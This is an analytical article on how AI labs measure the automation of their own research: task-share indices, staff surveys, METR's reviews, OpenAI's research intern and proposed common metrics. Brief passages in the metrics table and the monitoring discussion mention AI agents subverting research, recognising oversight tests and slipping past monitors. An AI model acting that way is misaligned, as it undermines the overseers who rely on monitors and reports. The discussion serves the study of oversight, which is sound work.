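AI leads 60 percent of the work if every task counts equally, 33 percent if every kind of task counts equally, and 10 percent if tasks are weighted by staff hours. None of these weightings is neutral. People spend less time on a task once AI leads it, so weighting by current staff hours gives less weight to the tasks AI has taken over. Counting every task equally can overstate AI's share, because agents can create huge numbers of small tasks. Reuters reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's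 main internal platform at any one time in August.

The share also depends on how the list divides work into tasks. If "run an experiment" is a single task, a careful rater might choose "collaborates", because a person still interprets the outcome. If the list splits it into writing the code, launching the run, plotting the data and interpreting the outcome, AI may lead three of the four. Epoch AI split tasks wherever it thought AI would automate the parts at very different times. That makes the list more informative, but it also allows the share to rise earlier than it would with broader tasks.

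New work can also raise the share. Suppose staff do 100 tasks in February and Claude leads none. By August they still do the same 100 in the same way, but Claude also leads 35 tasks that nobody would have bothered with before. Claude now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26 percent, without having taken over any task from a person. Claude's 800 fixes of April 2026 were work of this kind, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the 26 percent such work makes up.

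The rise from under 1 to 26 percent may also overstate how much the average level changed. If about a quarter of the work moved from "collaborates" to "leads" and the rest stayed where it was, the average level rose by only a quarter of a step. Many tasks may have been just below the "leads" threshold in February, and the share above a threshold exaggerates how abrupt such a change is. The change isn't trivial, though, since handing over a whole task is different from handing over chunks of it.

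Then there is the rater. Business Today reports that Anthropic itself lists the use of AI to evaluate AI-generated work among the difficulties. The effect of rating errors follows from simple arithmetic:

measured share = true share × (1 − missed) + (1 − true share) × wrongly counted

If the true share is 20 percent, and the rater misses a tenth of the AI-led tasks and wrongly counts a tenth of the others, the measured share is 26 percent. But a rater that wrongly counted a tenth of the other tasks could not have produced February's share of less than 1 percent. Either the Claude model used as the rater does not overcount in general, or its errors became more common as more tasks became borderline. Human raters could check which is true by grading a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's answers. Anthropic would also have to use the same rater every month, since a newer model with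 different standards could change the measured share even if the work stayed the same.

### Doing the work and speeding it up

Even a perfect index of this kind would measure who does the research, not how fast it advances. Claude could lead every task in a project without shortening it by a day if each experiment still had to wait two weeks for computing time. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, nevertheless called the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models.

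The dates also show that the speedup and the share of work Claude leads are only loosely connected. METR's estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace covers the period since October 2025, yet Claude led less than 1 percent of the work as late as February 2026. Part of the explanation is that AI did not cause all of the early acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's view that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. The other part is that AI can speed up research without leading it. Infobae reports that METR learned research at Anthropic still advances mainly with AI's assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions. A researcher at the "assists" or "collaborates" level may save a great deal of time, which the 26 percent figure does not count.

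### What the staff reported

Surveys come closer to measuring speed because respondents estimate how much more they produce. In the March 2026 poll about Claude Mythos Preview, the median estimate among 130 research employees was about four times. The question covered the kinds of project people would have been doing anyway, which was meant to exclude the extra tasks that can inflate a count of code or of AI-led work.

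Someone who has worked with AI every day for two years, though, will find it hard to imagine working without it. Anthropic concedes in its footnotes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the biases involved or about exactly what the question covered. It also cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic still considers it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster with AI.

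Later self-reports gave higher figures, about 6 times with Claude Mythos 5 and about 12 in October, but some of the apparent growth may come from who answered and how Anthropic or METR combined the answers. The earlier figure of 4 is a median across research teams, while The Indian Express describes the 12 as an average among people who used the most capable internal model. A few answers as high as 50 can raise an average without changing the median.

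Anthropic used the staff survey that METR reviewed in May 2026 for the opposite purpose, as part of its evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do its researchers' work. It needed that evidence for its February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field.

Besides the small sample and the framing, METR criticized the answer options as too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". If 20 people were asked such a question and all said no, the share of all staff who would say yes could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. If 19 said no and one left it blank, it could be as high as 15 percent. The mistake hardly changes this upper limit, but it favoured the conclusion Anthropic was defending, and METR treated it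 as a significant issue.

METR's larger objection was that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report and wrote a second review with those changes in mind. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still contains this objection and the doubts about calibrated answers.

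METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. A company can reach the right conclusion from a bad survey, which is a reason to check the method separately from the conclusion.

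### Felt speed and measured speed

METR's doubts about surveys go back to an experiment it ran in early 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced programmers worked through 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent, but they took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI.

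That result is now out of date as a measure of AI tools. In February 2026 METR published an update from a larger experiment with newer ones. Programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considered the estimates unreliable and thought they probably understated the speedup. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so they declined to take part or held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most.

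The gap between programmers' estimates and their measured speed has not become outdated in the same way. The programmers in 2025 thought theyked took 20 percent less time, which means working 1.25 times as fast, but they took 19 percent longer, which means working 0.84 times as fast. They therefore overestimated their speed by about half. If Anthropic's researchers did the same, their fourfold estimate would fall to about 2.7. There is no good reason to expect exactly the same error from different people using much stronger models, but an error this large shows that a poll is weak evidence without a measurement to check it against.

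A randomized trial needs people willing to work without AI. METR had difficulty finding them, and this will get harder, because a lab competing with others has little reason to make its researchers work without AI.

### Tests with an answer to check

Anthropic also tests research skills directly by asking each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model, without breaking the code. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. In an unusually specific footnote, Anthropic warns against reading the 52x as a real-world training speedup, because the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves.

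Anthropic also tested judgement, using 129 moments in research sessions where a researcher had taken a detour. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked each for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 64 percent of cases, up from 51 percent for the best model of November 2025.

The researchers had chosen poorly in all of these moments, so their choices were easier to beat than those in ordinary research. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the person's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The 64 percent figure is in the article's main text, and the 20 percent figure is in a footnote. Together, they suggest that a model could be useful as a second opinion but still a poor replacement for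 a good researcher.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached this goal.

OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. The company chose the goal and the deadline, wrote the definition, took the measurements and announced success on time. This doesn't make the claim false, but a yes-or-no milestone gives outsiders less information than a series of numbers would.

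One of the figures behind it, reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), is that more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. If 80 percent of such tasks succeeded, for instance, fewer than 40 percent succeeded without help. These tasks are also much shorter than the "few days" in the definition, if both durations refer to the time a person would need. Longer tasks would probably need help more often, because an agent has more opportunities to go wrong.

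The intern's need for help doesn't contradict the claim, because the definition includes human direction and real interns need plenty of it. On Epoch AI's scale, the intern would fall between "collaborates" and "leads", depending on whether the person only corrected its course or had to make the main decisions. The two companies' figures can't be compared more closely than that, because Anthropic rated kinds of task across its research, while OpenAI counted interventions in tasks that succeeded.

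Still, the rate of human help is the kind of figure that investors in Presto lacked.

OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express quotes the company as "making strong progress" towards it.

### Whether progress has doubled

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, sets the threshold of two years' progress in one year. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

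Anthropic uses a strict baseline for a doubling, comparing the pace of progress both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it achieved before AI contributed much. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration if it continues.

By this standard, Anthropic's reports on individual models show no doubling. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz cites an estimate of at least 1.5 times the earlier pace from the system card (the developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Opus 5.5. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. Infobae explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic concludes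 that this model has not met the threshold either, but describes the assessment as uncertain.

Lorica reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's fastest earlier period was 20 percent quicker than that baseline, the 1.9 figure falls to about 1.6.

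METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Eighty percent of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times the old one. The policy doesn't require AI to cause the whole doubling, but 1.7 is the more relevant figure for how much AI speeds up research.

### How 12 can fit with 2

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how large a gain individual researchers would need for the company to see a twofold gain. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

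Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If computing power supplies 40 percent of normal progress and keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve 2.7 times as fast for total progress to double (0.4 + 0.6 × 2.7 ≈ 2). Cotra gives a range of about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain.

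Finding better algorithms in turn requires both researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, labour must grow by the square of the desired speedup, so a speedup of 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones faster, so Cotra guesses that sustaining a doubled pace now takes about a tenfold gain. She notes that this is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain that staff reported.

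Others put the necessary gain elsewhere:

| Estimate | Gain in researchers' speed needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research | About 5 |
| AI Futures Project's model | About 8 |
| Cotra | About 10 |
| Anthropic | About 40 |

The first, second and fourth come from *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would require a productivity gain roughly ten times what it observed, which Redwood Research takes to mean about 40x. Redwood Research considered that far too high, and it also doubted that staff were four times as productive.

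The disagreement matters because what a survey implies depends on the conversion. If doubling takes a gain of 40, the self-reported 12 is well below the threshold, but if it takes 5, Anthropic should have passed the threshold some time ago. METR's estimate of nearly 2 fits Cotra's conversion best, but only if the self-reports are about right. If the 12 is inflated, the estimate would fit a lower conversion just as well.

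### A threshold met by expectation

Cotra wrote on 6 November that, from her reading of METR's report and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days later, the company told investors that it had met the threshold, but gave a different reason. In the second amendment to its prospectus, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic based the determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

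This is compatible with the previous day's system card. The card assesses one model, and the policy allows the company to "observe or expect" a doubling. That wording makes sense because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for them would adopt its safety measures late. In an amendment of 2 November, Anthropic acknowledges that it has in the past identified a significant acceleration only afterwards.

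But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a count. The filing omits the names of the future models, the acceleration Anthropic expects from them and any date. METR saw forecasts for future models, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from passing them on. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who defended those redactions, wrote that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to ETV Bharat. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

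### Which figures made the headlines

Most news outlets led with the 26 percent figure and put the finding that Claude did nothing autonomously further down. Reuters used "leads a quarter of work" in its headline, and Bloomberg described Claude as "driving" the research. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) kept the quotation marks around "leads".

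The August estimate of less than a doubling received less attention. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) mentioned it in the text, under a headline about early signs of acceleration. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November determination in Anthropic's newsroom, although it was arguably bigger news than the 26 percent figure.

Anthropic disclosed the 20 percent figure on strong human decisions and the doubts about its poll, and the evidence that over half of OpenAI's successful tasks needed help was public within days of the company's announcement. A company that only wanted to inflate its figures would not have published much of this. But readers are far more likely to see an opening paragraph than a footnote, so a company can be candid in the full text and still leave most people knowing only the flattering number.

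Reporting a low share of computing power spent on safety is better evidence of candour than reporting a speedup below 2, because a low speedup reassures regulators, while a low safety share pleases neither regulators nor the public. Anthropic reported in the same September post that safety work received about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July, and about 12 percent of the computing power used by AI-run research. It called these figures conservative because it had counted work that helps both safety and capability as capability work.

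The November determination is the most ambiguous of all. Anthropic published it eight days before pricing its shares, in a filing that carries legal liability. In it, the company admits that a danger it had planned for has arrived sooner than some of its own measurements indicated. The determination is also the best news in the filing for an investor who believes in a loop in which each Claude helps build the next.

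## Proposed common measures, and a worked reconciliation of a speedup figure

Readers can't compare Anthropic's 26 percent with OpenAI's research intern, because each company chose its own measure. Researchers had proposed common measures months before either figure appeared. In January 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a list of indicators from an expert workshop. In March, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposed fourteen metrics and described the limitations of each.

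### Fourteen metrics and their weak points

Chan and colleagues wanted data on how much AI research AI does, how fast AI improves, and whether people can still oversee the work. The third column of the table shows how a company could benefit from each metric's limitations, deliberately or not.

| Metric | What it would show | How it could mislead | Who would report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI's scores on research tests | Whether AI could do the work | Publishing only strong results; training on the test questions | Companies |
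| 2. Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Choosing tasks that favour one kind of team | Companies, outside researchers |
| 3. Sabotage drills | How often oversight catches an AI told to subvert research | Planting sabotage that is easy to spot | Companies |
| 4. Tests for unwanted goals and behaviour | How much oversight the AI needs | Training on the tests; the AI may recognize them | Companies, outside testers |
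| 5. Computing power needed for a fixed score | How fast methods improve | Choosing a favourable test or model size | Companies, or an industry total |
| 6. Staff surveys | How much faster each team feels | Leading questions | Companies, with surveys designed outside |
| 7. AI's part in major decisions | AI's influence on training runs and releases | Staff understating AI's role | Companies, confidentially to governments |
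| 8. Researchers' time by activity | A shift from doing the work to directing AI | Loose categories | Companies, with software built outside |
| 9. Defects in AI's work | Whether review keeps up | A narrow definition of "defect" | Companies |
| 10. Subversion incidents | How often AI undermines real research | Weak monitoring, which finds few | Companies, confidentially to governments |
| 11. Number and performance of researchers | Whether fewer people do the work | Reclassifying staff | Companies; outsiders can estimate it |
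| 12. Computing power by activity | A shift towards AI used internally | Relabelling jobs | Companies, governments, outside estimates |
| 13. Computing's share of research spending | Machines replacing labour | Changes in chip prices | Companies, confidentially to governments |
| 14. List of AI permissions | What AI may do without approval | Approvals that are a formality | Companies |

Companies would collect most of these figures themselves. Chan and colleagues concede that this makes the figures hard to verify, and suggest hiring outside organizations to run the surveys or confirm the results. They also want governments to set up confidential reporting for the most sensitive metrics, perhaps publishing only industry totals. Companies would then have less reason to withhold figures for fear of competitors seeing them, but investors wouldn't see any individual company's figures either.

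Some metrics can be interpreted only together. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring systems blocked one in every 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by its AI agents, or over 21,000 decisions. The low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss a lot. A sabotage drill would help distinguish these explanations by testing how many planted attempts the monitors catch. If they caught only half, and real attempts were equally hard to spot, the true rate would be about twice the reported one.

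But if reporting stayed voluntary, a company could publish only the three or four metrics that looked best. Most of the fourteen metrics also measure automation that has already happened, so they would give little warning.

### What the CSET workshop recommended

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a July 2025 workshop with people from AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits. It marks which indicators are easy to collect and which would be especially valuable. Three indicators related to the speed of research received both marks: the length of the tasks AI can complete, the rate at which training methods improve, and researchers' own impressions.

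They also considered data on the size and sophistication of the tasks companies hand to AI especially valuable, but harder to collect. They suggested measuring how often people step in and the fraction of improvements for which an AI would deserve to be first author.

OpenAI has since published something close to both. The November 2026 edition of its *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds that staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind two recent models. It also reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents.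 The success rate could therefore rise because people had learned which tasks not to delegate.

The workshop's participants doubted that better data would settle their main disagreement. Some expected automation to speed up research more and more, and others expected it to stall at tasks that AI cannot do. Both groups see support for their view when AI takes over another group of tasks, either as a sign of acceleration or as a sign that the easy tasks are running out.

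They generally favoured more transparency but disagreed on how much should be compulsory. One option is to give the government detailed figures and the public a more general report. The US government could ask for the figures through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or demand them under existing powers such as the Defense Production Act. Toner and colleagues warn that a strict duty to disclose could lead company lawyers to stop the informal sharing that already takes place. The SEC heard a similar objection in 2003 and dropped its stricter proposals for earnings releases. A law could also require indicators that soon go out of date. Toner and colleagues therefore suggest protecting employees who reveal dangerous but legal activities, since most whistleblower laws cover only illegal ones.

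### Who uses a shared scale, and what the law requires

Epoch AI hoped that its task list would give researchers a common vocabulary, for example in the documents that developers publish with new models. Joe Kwon, who co-wrote the list, had also worked on the fourteen metrics. As of late November 2026, Anthropic appears to be the only developer that has published figures on Epoch AI's scale of automation levels.

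OpenAI adopted a different part of the framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI sorted its agents' activity into Epoch AI's six phases of research and found that high-level planning remained rare. OpenAI did not assign automation levels. Its later, more detailed success rates range from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure.

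Converting these rates into automation levels requires knowing how people work with the agents. If an agent succeeds alone in 79 percent of cases but a researcher still checks every one, the task is at "leads". If nobody checks, the task may be at "autonomous", with a 21 percent failure rate.

Campbell reports that Anthropic believes any frontier developer could use its own data and outside validation to reproduce Anthropic's index. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several organizations lasting access to its internal systems, partly so that they can monitor such metrics. These evaluators could check Anthropic's ratings, but another developer would have to adopt the same task list and weights before anyone could compare the two companies' indexes.

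No law in force in November 2026 appears to require developers to publish automation figures. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act comes closest. As Chan and colleagues explain, it requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. A developer can comply without giving any figures. Toner and colleagues found in January that neither this law nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI did much to reveal indicators of automation. They add that EU law may not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU. In November, OpenAI was still calling for a requirement to track and report such indicators.

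### From a code multiple to the pace of research

Even if there is no common measure, readers could ask for a reconciliation between a published speedup figure and the change in the pace of research, like the one Regulation G requires for adjusted earnings. Anthropic's multiples of 8 and 45 for code per engineer are good figures to try this on.

The central step is again Amdahl's law, speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k), where s now stands for the share of the original work that AI accelerates and k for how many times faster that share becomes. Nobody outside Anthropic knows s for its engineers, so the values below are only illustrations:

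| Share accelerated (s) | k = 8 | k = 45 | Upper limit, however large k is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.28 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.78 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.33 | 4.59 | 5 |

Raising s from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the speedup much more than raising k from 8 to 45, yet a code multiple contains no information about s. The last few percent of the work matter most. At k = 45, the speedup is 14 if AI accelerates 95 percent of the work and 45 if it accelerates everything. Chan and colleagues warn of this effect in their own metrics, which might hardly move while progress speeds up dramatically when AI masters the last task that depends on people.

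Lines of code don't measure k either. With s = 0.5 and k = 8, an engineer finishes 1.78 times as many projects. If each project needs as much code as before, the engineer also merges 1.78 times as much code. For the total to rise eightfold, each project would have to contain 4.5 times as much code. With k = 45, a 45-fold rise would require 23 times as much code per project. Longer programs and extra experiments may explain part of the increase, or AI may have sped up the other half of the job too.

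A full reconciliation therefore needs several more adjustments. The first removes code that adds length but no function. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports OpenAI's own caution that a rising line count does not necessarily mean research progress. The second removes tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. The third accounts for coding's share of the job, and the fourth for review, because people have to read what AI writes. The last accounts for computing power, which Help Net Security notes could matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

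The next table is a worked example of these items with invented amounts. It uses the code multiple as a first guess at k, which assumes that engineers still code for the same number of hours a day. If they now code for fewer hours, the true k is higher.

| Item | Invented assumption | 8, s = 0.5 | 45, s = 0.5 | 8, s = 0.8 | 45, s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published multiple | Same coding hours as before | 8 | 45 | 8 | 45 |
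| Longer code | Twice as many lines for the same function | 4 | 22.5 | 4 | 22.5 |
| Extra tasks | Half of all code, with no effect on research | 2 | 11.25 | 2 | 11.25 |
| Coding's share of the job | Amdahl's law | 1.33 | 1.84 | 1.67 | 3.69 |
| Review | 10 percent of the original time, now doubled per project | 1.18 | 1.55 | 1.43 | 2.69 |
| Computing power | Unchanged, and as important as labour | **1.08** | **1.25** | **1.20** | **1.64** |

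The review item follows from the longer code, since twice as many lines take twice as long to read. The last item uses Cotra's square-root formula.

With these assumptions, research speeds up by between 8 and 64 percent. Other assumptions are just as defensible, since extra tasks are rarely worthless and an AI reviewer may save people from reading everything. Without the deductions for longer code, extra tasks and review, the result in the last column rises to 2.14. Computing power may also have grown, which would raise all four results. The same code multiple is therefore compatible with almost no acceleration and with a doubling of research speed.

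A developer could replace many of these guesses with records. Time tracking would show coding's share of the job and the hours spent on review, and a log of computing jobs would show whether experiments were waiting for compute. Mowshowitz lists the data METR saw at Anthropic, which included lines of code, spending on AI agents and training compute. Identifying the extra tasks would still require judgement, because someone has to decide what engineers would have done without AI.

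### No audited figure at the other end

AT&T's reconciliation for late 2001 had a known figure at each end, so a missing item would have left a gap. A mistake in this table would leave no such gap, even with perfect records, because only the starting figure for a code multiple is public and the assumptions determine the final one.

Research pace has no agreed and audited measure equivalent to GAAP earnings. Even such a measure would not be enough to identify the items in the reconciliation. Suppose everyone agreed that work had sped up 1.9 times. By Amdahl's law alone, coding would have become 19 times as fast if it was half the job, but only about 2.5 times as fast if it was 80 percent.

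METR's estimate from Anthropic's benchmark scores is the best-developed candidate for such an anchor. It measures what the research produced, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But METR would not have been surprised by a true value of 1.3 or 3, and the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. A point on Anthropic's index also does not represent a fixed amount of research, so if later points are easier to gain, the index rises faster even when the pace of research has not changed.

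OpenAI has a similar index. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, it has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against 14 points a year in Epoch AI's estimate since late 2024. The ratio of the two is 1.17, far below Anthropic's 1.9. But Epoch AI's period includes most of OpenAI's, so this ratio compares recent progress partly with itself, whereas METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period before it. An anchor would therefore need a fixed baseline as well as a fixed index.

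Developers could instead measure how much less computing power they need each year to reach the same score. Toner and colleagues rate such measures as valuable and feasible, and they are closer to what researchers improve. However, the result depends on the size of the models. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs, but 26 times as efficient in runs with 30 times as much computing power. A company could report either number for the same invention. It might also have to train extra models to measure the gain, and many developers stopped disclosing their training compute in 2024.

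One advantage of using the length of tasks that AI can complete as an anchor is that an outside organization, METR, measures it. But Anthropic quotes METR as saying that Claude Mythos Preview was already near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. The measure is therefore of little use here, because it stops working when progress is fastest.

Counting experiments would avoid the problem of benchmarks, but the count can rise without any speedup from AI. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, according to Help Net Security, but the company had also made more computing power available. A researcher can also double the count by splitting one experiment into two.

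OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the most advanced coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40 percent of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. If six people with agents are worth ten without them, agents make each person about 1.67 times as productive. If 70 percent of the computing power with agents is worth all of it without them, agents are worth a 43 percent increase in computing power. Both values are far below the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. People may think harder about a trade-off than about a multiple, but this trade-off was still hypothetical. Respondents may also dislike losing colleagues for reasons unrelated to output, or have assumed that they could keep using older agents.

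Only computing's share of research spending is directly linked to audited accounts, because a listed US company must disclose its total research and development expense. The split between computing and staff would still need checking, and the share can change even when the research does not. If a laboratory spends $4 billion on computing and $1 billion on everything else, computing's share is 80 percent. If computing prices rise by half, the share becomes 86 percent for the same research. An auditor could confirm both percentages without showing whether research had become faster.
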